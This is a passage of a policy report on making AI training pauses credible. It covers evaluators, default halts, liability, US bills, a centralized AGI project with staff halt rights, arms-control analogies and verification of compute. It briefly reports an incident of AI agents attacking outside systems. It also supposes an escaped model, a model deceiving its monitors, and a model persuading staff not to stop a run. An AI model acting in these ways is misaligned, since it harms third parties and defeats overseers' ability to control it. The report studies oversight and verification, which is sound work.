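Banks must also issue bonds that absorb losses, an arrangement called bail-in. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 82 of deposits, 12 of these bonds and 6 from shareholders. It then loses 10. The shareholders lose their 6, the bondholders lose 4, and the remaining 8 of bonds turn into shares. The bank now has assets of 90, deposits of 82 and new owners, and it stays open without public money. Because bondholders know they could lose money, they should also charge a reckless bank more interest.

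The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, evaluated the reforms in 2021. It found that big banks had become more resilient and easier to wind down, and that investors gave less weight to the prospect of a rescue. But it also found that some obstacles to winding banks down remained, and that governments were still supporting some failing banks.

### The failures of 2023

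Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so those depositors should have borne part of the loss. Two days later the government used a legal exception to protect all deposits. The exception needs the approval of the Treasury secretary and two-thirds majorities on the boards of the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer, and all three agreed over a weekend. The bank's shareholders got nothing, and the insurer recovered the cost of the exception, about $16 billion, from other banks.

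Credit Suisse was a better test because it was one of the thirty or so banks the reforms were mainly designed for. It had a living will and plenty of bail-in bonds, but on 19 March the Swiss government used emergency powers to arrange a sale to its rival UBS for 3 billion francs, with a state guarantee against up to 9 billion francs of losses and very large central bank loans. Ministers feared that following the living will would set off an international crisis.

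The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that FINMA had broad powers and used many of them, but never the strongest. It did order the bank to write off about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds, and in October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the order unlawful.

The reforms shifted large losses onto investors in both banks in 2023, but they did much less to stop governments from stepping in. A state that wants to rescue a firm can apparently set aside even a detailed plan in a weekend, and it could probably ignore a plan for pausing AI at least as easily.

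Living wills may still be worth copying. An AI developer could write down how it would halt training, including which computing contracts it could cancel, how it would keep its researchers, and which older model its customers would use. If officials knew the developer could survive a halt, they would find it harder to justify preventing one.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the step that would let outsiders verify a promise to go slower. They would check whether a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic's evaluators have started work, according to his November essay. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also calls for outside evaluators, but it is only "morally binding", in President Trump's words (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating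 ambition*). A White House body has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Publishing evaluation results changes a developer's incentives by making bad results harder to hide. It also gives outsiders a chance to see whether the trigger for a pause has occurred. But evaluators who can only publish depend on someone else to act on their findings.

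Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for pay, has known steps for moving from asking a question to issuing an order, and can freeze a product or block a dividend. Anthropic's evaluators have none of these. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a pooled fund and letting one named person halt three things: training above a set amount of computing power, the release of a model above a set level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. That person wouldn't report to the chief executive, and the company couldn't dismiss them.

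Anthropic has proposed a law that would partly address the problem of developers paying their evaluators. It would require evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning them so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

A company can end a voluntary arrangement, and a contract binds only those who sign it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the stops in such a contract should take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed, as is the case with many treaties. This protects the first company to sign from being overtaken while it waits, but it lets one important holdout delay the stops for everyone. A government that wanted training to continue could classify the evaluators' findings, but hiding the existence of a report would be harder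 if the contract required the evaluators to announce each one.

### Halts that end only with permission

A rule can also make stopping the default, so that training or release goes ahead only after an outside body clears it. The cap on Boeing's production and the American system for approving medicines both work this way.

Whether a release can go ahead by default matters most when the regulator is slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the deadline as the weak point of a proposed federal framework. The framework would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. But CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI didn't finish in time. The rule's strength would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to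 meet the deadline.

Suppose developers finish ten models a year and CAISI has the staff to check five. If developers can release a model once the review deadline passes, the other five go out unchecked, so a government that wants speed can underfund the agency. If models have to wait for clearance, the same government has a reason to hire more evaluators.

No company can sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. In 1992 drug companies agreed to pay fees so that the agency could hire more reviewers, and over the next decade approval times fell by roughly half.

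The FDA also provides a rare example of a default halt that held when the government wanted to move faster. In the autumn of 2020 President Trump wanted a Covid vaccine before the November election. The FDA insisted that companies follow volunteers for about two months after their last dose, which made that impossible. The White House at first held up the new guidelines, but the agency published the requirement anyway and authorised the first vaccine in December. The manufacturers helped by publicly promising not to apply too early. An AI regulator might not get this support from a national champion that wanted to keep going.

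Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every AI laboratory publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Each laboratory would also say in advance which checks it must finish before its next step. During the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its significance until an audit in July.

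A default halt needlessly delays a model that turns out to be harmless, and someone can still clear the model to proceed. Termination was also the default under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, but the Pentagon could certify its own programmes to keep them going.

### Paying a developer to stay paused

A government could keep paying a developer during a pause and take the money back if the developer resumed without clearance. In the earlier example, pausing cost the developer 30 and carrying on cost it 10, so the payment and the forfeit together must exceed 20. If the state pays 12 towards the pause and the developer would forfeit a deposit of 10 by breaking it, pausing costs 18 and carrying on costs 20, so the developer pauses. Splitting the sum this way also encourages developers less to start risky training runs than paying the whole 20 or more would.

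The United States has long paid farmers to leave land idle. Under the Conservation Reserve Program, farmers sign contracts for 10 to 15 years and receive a yearly rent. A farmer who breaks the contract generally has to repay all the rent with interest. This works well as long as the government wants the land left idle. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and food prices rose, the Department of Agriculture let farmers in the last year of their contracts leave without repaying anything.

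Conditional funding, such as a deposit forfeited for breaking the pause, could hold an AI developer to a pause that its government supports. It would do little to restrain a government that had come to see the pause as a mistake. Even if an independent trustee held the deposit, the government could still make up the developer's loss with a new contract.

### State shares without votes

If a government owns shares in a developer, it can give up its voting rights and have someone other than the company's regulator manage the shares. A minister then can't use the shareholding to replace a chief executive who wants to pause, and the regulator doesn't have to explain a fall in the shares' value.

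After rescuing Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) in 2008, Britain put its stakes in rescued banks into a separate company, UK Financial Investments, and many of its RBS shares carried no votes. In November 2014, when the state still owned about four-fifths of RBS, the financial regulator fined the bank £217 million for failings in its currency trading. It fined four private banks between £216 million and £234 million each on the same day, so state ownership evidently didn't spare RBS.

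Ministers were less restrained than the regulator. RBS's chief executive, Stephen Hester, left in 2013 amid reports that the Treasury wanted him gone. The same year, a parliamentary commission concluded that the separate company hadn't kept the government at a distance.

Non-voting shares also prevent a government from ordering a pause as an owner, so they suit a country that already has a strong regulator. They don't reduce a government's desire to win a race with China.

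### Liability that the state can't refund

A law could make developers pay for the harm they cause and forbid the government to reimburse them. A similar rule already bars British financial firms from insuring themselves against their regulators' fines. In the earlier example, a fine of 25 deterred the developer only if it thought the chance of a refund was below 20 percent. A ban on refunds could therefore work even if the developer still saw a small chance of getting one.

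A ban on reimbursing a developer's fines could have loopholes, as American purchasing rules do. A contractor normally can't charge the government for a fine it incurs by breaking the law, but it can if it broke the law by following the terms of the contract or an official's written instructions. A 1958 law also lets agencies promise to cover a defence contractor's losses from unusually dangerous work. An official who wanted a developer to continue despite a pause could use either provision, so a ban for AI would have to rule out both.

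The main strength of liability is that the people who enforce it don't work for the government. Victims can sue even if a minister objects, and judges are hard to dismiss. But victims can usually sue only after someone has been harmed. Charity hazard would also remain, since no law can stop a later legislature from paying for a disaster. Mowshowitz supports keeping liability but says it isn't enough on its own, and quotes Amodei arguing that complying with AI regulation shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

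### What the federal bills and state laws would do

Congress has three substantial bills on frontier AI. The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Its core comes from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from that June. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte. Hashim and colleagues compare her version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor.

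Three states already have laws governing AI developers. New York's RAISE Act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

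| Law or bill | Main requirements | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; binding safety standards; liability for models' unintended actions | The commerce secretary | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release, with checks by independent organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Bill |
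| FRONTIER Act, revised | Checks by independent organisations; no binding federal safety standards | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Bill |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | Nobody | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Nobody | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
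| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Nobody | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The state laws can make it public when a developer breaks its own promise to pause, and can punish the developer for hiding an incident, but they can't force it to pause. All three federal bills would let the government block a dangerous model.

Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the speed of development. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow or the resources that go into building models. CAISI could also require a minimum of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. That is the closest any of the bills comes to a training halt. Most of the act would take 18 months to come into force, but emergency orders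 to halt would be available almost immediately.

The definition of the trigger also matters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft's definition of a critical safety incident, unlike those in the California and New York laws, didn't require anyone to have been hurt. A regulator could therefore respond to a warning sign. But the draft left out cases where a model deceives the people monitoring it, which would be one of the most important warnings.

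### Would these laws bind a firm the government partly owns?

A minority government stake wouldn't by itself exempt a developer from any of these arrangements. In 1824 the US Supreme Court ruled that a government that becomes a partner in a trading company gives up its sovereign privileges in that company's business. A developer in which the federal government owned 5 percent would remain an ordinary company that people could sue and states could regulate.

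The law would still apply, but the federal government might not enforce it. All three federal bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which already manages the government's stake in Intel and might manage shares in an AI developer. Under the June draft, the commerce secretary would also appoint CAISI's director, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. The secretary could then be responsible for both the value of the shares and the decision whether to block the company's next model. Amodei seems to have had a related worry. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving the government power to block a model, through a regulator like the FAA, but requiring protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

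The most reliable provisions for a developer partly owned by the federal government are therefore those that someone outside that government can enforce: liability to third parties, the duty to publish, whistleblower protection, and the state laws. State attorneys general can enforce the state laws without a conflict of interest from federal shares in the developer.

Congress could remove that safeguard. The June draft might have overridden all three states' frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would also have let the federal government suspend and replace a state's lawsuit by filing its own, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains. An administration that wanted to protect its champion could have used a mild federal case to block a serious state one. None of the three current bills overrides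 stronger state laws, and leaving those laws in place may do more to bind a state-backed developer than some of the bills' own safety provisions.

### Pause rules for a single government project

If the government took over frontier development completely, it would both own the developer and write the rules. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) designs pause rules for an American project of this kind to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. She takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea.

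In the arrangement Hastings-Woodhouse describes, anyone on the technical staff could halt a training run at once by asking a single point of contact. That person would have no dealings with the model, so it couldn't persuade them not to stop the run. Longer halts would need more senior approval. Staff might have to write a justification within an hour and take it to the project's board within several more hours. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse the power to stop, but the need for approval after the first hour or so limits the damage.

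The project would also have to stop at set checkpoints, such as before training, before using a finished model internally, and before giving it access to new systems. At each one, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is safe. Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. She thinks the science isn't yet good enough to make such a case for very advanced models, so pauses would probably be necessary.

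Congress would need to give the board binding authority. The American safety board for nuclear weapons sites can make recommendations that the Department of Energy has to answer but can reject, so Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model because its rules are binding. But in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the commission's members, Christopher Hanson. A president who wanted the AI project to continue could try to dismiss members of its board too.

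The voting rule could make it harder for a president to end a pause by dismissing board members. Suppose a five-seat board needs a four-fifths vote to proceed, and two members are opposed. If the law counts only the members in office, the president can dismiss both opponents and win three to nothing. If it counts all five seats, filled or not, proceeding still takes four votes, and the dismissals gain the president nothing until the Senate confirms a replacement. Congress could also give members long terms that end in different years.

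A single project would have no domestic rivals, so it could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. But it would also remove several outside checks. States generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress allows it, and suing the government is harder than suing a company. No private developer would be left to refuse an order to continue, as Anthropic refused the Defense Department.

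### Which devices survive a government that wants to continue?

The ranking below is a judgement of how well each arrangement would bind an elected government that wants its champion to keep training after a bad test result. It assumes that each arrangement is well designed and that the government obeys the courts.

| Rank | Device | How the government could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A legal halt that only an independent body can lift | Change the law, or dismiss members and win approval for new ones |
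| 2 | Liability without reimbursement, together with state laws | Persuade Congress to override them |
| 3 | Embedded evaluators who publish their findings | Classify the findings, or read them and do nothing |
| 4 | Non-voting shares held apart from the regulator | Use contracts, licences or informal pressure instead |
| 5 | A prepared plan for surviving a pause | Ignore it, as the Swiss government did with Credit Suisse's |
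| 6 | Funding that continues during a pause | Stop paying, or refund the forfeit |
| 7 | A minister's power to block a model | Decide not to use it |

The independent body ranks first because the government would have to defeat it openly, which takes time. Liability ranks second because it takes effect after the harm is done, although it is the hardest for a minister to influence. Evaluators are a distant third because they can embarrass a government but can't stop it. The arrangements ranked below them depend mostly on the government's goodwill.

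If the government wanted a pause and the developer didn't, the arrangements would rank very differently. A minister's power to block a model would be near the top, as Anthropic's experience in June showed, and conditional funding would be one of the more useful devices. These two would also be the first to fail if a later government changed its mind, but a government that was sincere about pausing would be tempted to choose them because they are quick and leave it in control.

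## Would a rival government believe the promise?

A government will find it much easier to accept a pause by its champion if foreign developers stop too. To get them to stop, it has to convince a rival government that the champion has stopped and won't quietly start again. Foreign officials would also doubt a private developer's promise, but state backing changes what they have to worry about.

### Why governments struggle to keep deals

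In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is that each government knows more than its rival about its own strength and willingness to fight, and has reasons to mislead. Another is that governments sometimes can't trust each other to keep a deal, even when neither has any secrets, because no higher authority can enforce it.

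A rival learns little from an announcement that a government can make without giving up or risking anything. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who had expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A rival would probably treat a press release about a paused AI model the same way. It would learn more from a step that a government planning to cheat would be reluctant to take, such as letting in foreign inspectors.

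Fearon illustrates the enforcement problem with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. The threat of later retaliation doesn't make the promise credible either, because the victim would be dead.

Suppose governments A and B are dividing something worth 1 in total, and A's share is x. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ if it attacks first and p₂ if B does, and fighting costs them c₁ and c₂. Neither attacks if

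p₁ − c₁ < x < p₂ + c₂.

The same arithmetic can describe two governments that have paused AI development and could secretly restart it. In an invented example, A has a 60 percent chance of winning the race if it restarts first and a 40 percent chance if B does. If either broke the pause, each would lose the equivalent of 15 percent of the benefits. A deal that gives A between 45 and 55 percent of the benefits would then hold. But if a longer secret head start changed A's chances to 80 and 20 percent, each government would cheat unless it got more than 65 percent of the benefits. No deal could give both that much, although both would gain from keeping one. Catching a restart early makes a pause easier to agree on because it shortens the head start.

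A deal can also fail because one country is about to become stronger. Suppose countries A and B are equally strong and share something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's. The winner of a war would keep everything, but fighting would cost B 1. B would accept half for ever, which is worth 5 today, because fighting now is worth only 4. But from next year A will have an 80 percent chance of winning a war, so it could demand 90 percent and B would give in. Even if A let B have everything this year, B would get only 1.9 in total. B therefore attacks now because of what A will be able to demand later, even if A has no wish to attack.

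*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk that a country would attack to stop a rival from building it first. A pause by the leader could reduce that risk, but only if the rival believed it. Fearon adds that a rising country can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. For example, a country with a large lead in AI might share computing power, though its national champion would surely object.

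Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things nobody can divide are really commitment problems too. The two sides could draw lots for the prize, but the loser might refuse to accept the result. This argument would apply to superintelligence, since two countries can't each be first to build it.

### What state backing changes

A government can pass a law that binds its champion, sign a treaty, and offer to stop if its rival stops too. A company has no authority to make that offer to a foreign government. China presumably cares about the progress of American AI as a whole, so it would have little reason to respond if Anthropic stopped while OpenAI and Google continued. If a country had only one frontier developer, that developer's pause would be a national pause, which a rival could match.

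The third step of Amodei's plan for pacing leaves this kind of global coordination to governments. The American government wouldn't need shares in any developer to arrange it, though a champion that expects compensation may resist less.

A government that can order a developer to pause can also order it to restart in secret. It can classify the work, forbid employees to talk, and pay for data centres through a military budget. A private company would find it harder to restart secretly, because it has investors to inform and employees who can leave and speak to journalists. It could still cheat with its government's help, so foreign officials would have some reason to suspect any American developer, whoever owned it.

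Chinese officials might also read too much into what a company does. The Cairo Review argues that if Washington treats frontier AI mainly as something to deny to China, Beijing will see every tie between a laboratory and the government as containment and every safety standard as a tool of exclusion. Chinese officials could then interpret a champion's pause as a bargaining move and its return to work as a government decision to race. The June order against Fable 5 may have encouraged this view, because if Washington can take a model offline within hours, Beijing can hold Washington partly responsible for the models it leaves running.

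Americans would have the same trouble believing Chinese developers. If Zhipu, which has state-backed investors, promised to stop training, American officials would want to know what the Chinese government had decided.

### How the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons

The United States has kept up one difficult halt, on explosive nuclear testing, for more than three decades. It carried out its last nuclear explosion under the Nevada desert on 23 September 1992. Congress then passed a nine-month moratorium, which President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed into law. The law allowed up to 15 tests after that and banned all testing after September 1996 unless another country tested.

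Three government-owned laboratories did the work. Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear parts of the weapons, and Sandia engineered most of the rest. Their leaders had long resisted a complete test ban, arguing that they needed explosions to check that ageing weapons still worked. President Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993 and told the laboratories to find other ways to do this.

| What the laboratories or their allies wanted | What they received |
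|---|---|
| To carry out some or all of the 15 tests | No tests |
| Freedom to set off very small nuclear explosions under a treaty | Only "subcritical" experiments, which never start a self-sustaining chain reaction |
| A well-funded research programme in place of testing | The Stockpile Stewardship Program, with a promise of about $4.5 billion a year for ten years |
| New machines | A giant laser at Livermore, an X-ray facility at Los Alamos, and some of the world's fastest computers |
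| A way back to testing | Money to keep the Nevada site ready, and a presidential promise to consider leaving a test-ban treaty if a vital weapon could no longer pass its yearly review |

Adjusted for inflation, the promised budget was larger than average Cold War spending on comparable work. Livermore's laser cost about $3.5 billion, roughly three times the early estimate, and opened years late. By 2024 Congress was giving the whole nuclear weapons programme about $19 billion a year, although much of that paid for new factories and weapon upgrades.

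Generous funding made the halt in nuclear testing easier for the laboratories to accept. In 1995 their directors assured Clinton that they could maintain the weapons without explosions, which helped him support a complete ban. They have since reported every year on whether a test is necessary, and their reports have never led the government to resume testing. An AI developer might similarly accept a training halt if its researchers had interesting, well-paid work in the meantime.

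The same funding made some foreign governments suspicious. India refused to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, partly because the treaty let the nuclear powers keep improving their weapons with computers and laboratory experiments. A rival government could make the same complaint about an AI developer that stopped training but spent billions on safety research, since some of that research would also make later models more capable.

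The United States also had less to lose than its rivals from a halt to nuclear testing. It had carried out 1,054 tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 45 by China, so a worldwide halt preserved its lead in knowledge. A country ahead in AI might favor a verified joint halt for the same reason, and the country behind might refuse it.

Foreign governments could check the US halt to nuclear testing. The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has more than 300 working stations and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. But the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never come into force, so a president can reverse the American halt without withdrawing from a treaty in force.

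President Trump appeared to do so on 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea. He wrote that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. On 5 November, President Vladimir Putin nonetheless told Russian officials to draw up proposals for possible test preparations.

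In February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020. The organisation that runs the monitoring network replied that one of its stations had recorded two tremors 12 seconds apart, too weak for it to determine the cause. The network can reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more, and both events were far smaller.

Trump's order doesn't appear to have led to an American nuclear explosion. The Energy Department has estimated that a fully instrumented test would take two to three years to prepare. That delay gives rivals time to respond, whereas a paused AI developer with its chips still in place could restart within days.

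### How the Soviet Union hid a weapons programme

The Soviet government promised to stop its work on biological weapons, then expanded it through Biopreparat. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat in 1973, officially as a civilian organisation for making vaccines and other medical products.

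It did make some of these products, which made the cover convincing, but its institutes also worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox for the military. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later estimated that it had employed about 30,000 people at some 40 sites. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, was built to produce anthrax in large quantities if war came. The Soviet government could therefore keep much of its capacity on standby without a huge stockpile for anyone to find.

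Foreign governments had hints. In 1979, at least 66 people died after anthrax escaped from a Sverdlovsk military plant that was not part of Biopreparat. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this explanation plausible. Britain and the United States learned far more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

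In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts used up time with long speeches and kept the visitors out of some areas. The team still saw equipment that was hard to explain as vaccine research, including chambers for testing germs in the air. But many of the machines could have had peaceful uses, so the visit couldn't settle whether the sites were doing weapons work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

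The Soviet side had also disbelieved a true promise. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Alibek and his colleagues were the people best placed to understand the evidence, but he wrote that they assumed the Americans were lying. By his account, he changed his mind only after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991, more than twenty years after the programme ended.

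Biopreparat kept tens of thousands of people on secret weapons work for years, which a private drug company could hardly have done without a government to pay for it and punish those who talked. A state could likewise announce that its AI champion had moved to medical research or safety work while using the same computers to continue training. The electricity use would be harder to hide than a bioweapons laboratory, but a foreign observer might not be able to tell what the electricity was for.

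### What a rival would have to check

To trust a training halt, a rival government would need to know where the other country's AI chips are and what they are running. For a deployment hold, it would instead need evidence about who is using a finished model.

| Claim | What outsiders can check now | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|
| Training halt: no unknown large data centres | Satellite images, power connections and chip sales | Smuggled chips, or many small sites |
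| Training halt: known chips aren't training a stronger model | Whether a site seems to be running | What its chips are computing |
| Training halt: researchers aren't preparing the next model | Very little | Ideas and small experiments |
| Deployment hold: the public can't use the model | Anyone can try to use it | Whether the same model is on sale under another name |
| Deployment hold: the developer and the army aren't using it | Leaks and occasional disclosures | Internal and classified use |
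| Deployment hold: nobody has kept a hidden copy | Almost nothing | Proving that every copy is gone |

Large data centres are fairly easy to find. A site with 100,000 advanced chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. In November 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched a public database that tracks very large data centres through satellite images and building permits. But if a government spread 100,000 chips over 100 sites, each site would need only 1.4 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary industrial building. Training would be slower and more awkward that way, but a government determined to cheat might still find it worthwhile.

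It is much harder to know what the chips are doing. Data centres use a great deal of power whether they are serving customers or training models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces enormous numbers of practice answers, which from outside can look very much like answers to customers.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways for governments to check each other's compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. They conclude that governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI work, but that some of the technology doesn't exist yet or still needs testing against serious attempts to defeat it.

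A monitoring device could, for instance, keep a tamper-proof record of a data centre's work. Inspectors would pick pieces of that record at random, repeat the calculations on a computer that both governments trust, and compare the results. If a country had secretly put 5 percent of its recorded work into training, 60 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one suspicious piece. This method can't detect training on chips that inspectors don't know exist.

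Better training methods also make small groups of chips more dangerous over time. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, drafted a treaty that would require countries to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or about two servers. Monitoring at that level would be far more intrusive than watching a few dozen giant data centres, and governments would worry that inspectors were stealing secrets.

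Embedded evaluators could help with some of these checks, but a rival government would probably want its own people among them, or at least people its opponent hadn't chosen. Cloud companies can also see who is renting large amounts of computing power. The Cairo Review suggests these companies may become quasi-regulators, since Amazon's cloud business reportedly warned about Fable 5. But a government could order its own cloud companies to keep quiet.

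A hold on deployment to ordinary customers is easier to confirm but may matter less to a rival. Chinese officials would care more about whether American spies were using a model than about whether the public could buy it. Judge Lin found that Anthropic can't switch off copies it has delivered to the Defense Department, so even an honest company couldn't promise Beijing that those copies were idle.

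Governments that had verified a halt would still have to agree on when to end it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, thinks current safety methods have "significant limitations". The institute sees no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Without such proof, one government could declare the danger over while another honestly disagreed.

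### What governments have promised so far

No public agreement between the United States and China covers a pause. Their most concrete commitments came from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Commitment or proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 September | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by or in November | Written, by both governments |
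| 25–26 September | A channel for communicating about AI incidents | Written, by both governments |
| 19 November | Humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI | Reported by the American treasury secretary |
| 30 November | The Manchester Compact, an international agreement on AI safety | British proposal |

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two September texts, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

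An incident channel could be useful during a pause. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, American officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. That would help with Fearon's problem of private information if Chinese officials believed the explanation. The channel would do little to reduce the temptation to restart in secret, because neither text provides for limits or inspections.

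The November commitment is weaker than the September commitments, which both governments published. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports one side's spoken account, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave on television the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the commitment would work. Even if they did, it would be very hard to verify, because an outsider can't see whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or just pressed a button.

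The two presidents also disagreed in public at the Shenzhen meeting, where Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi may be sincere, but a country whose developers are behind gives up little by calling for restraint, and American officials could reasonably suspect him of trying to slow American developers down.

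Meanwhile, Washington was tightening its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who think the new curbs will test the improved relationship. The curbs could also complicate a pause, because China might ask the United States to ease them in return for stopping. If the United States agreed, it would help its rival restart from a stronger position.

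Britain hopes to bring more countries in when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, describes how Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain in September as an honest broker. On 30 November he named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. It has four aims, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

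1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four requires a pause. The first would need somebody with the authority to stop a system. The third could give foreign governments evidence they now lack, if they accepted the experts as independent. Burnham has promised that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

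The G20 has found it easier to agree on promoting AI than on restraining it. In September 2026 it issued *The AI Prosperity Compact*, which opens with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. Burnham will need the support of an American president who opposes global rules and a Chinese government that has called for safety cooperation but hasn't publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.
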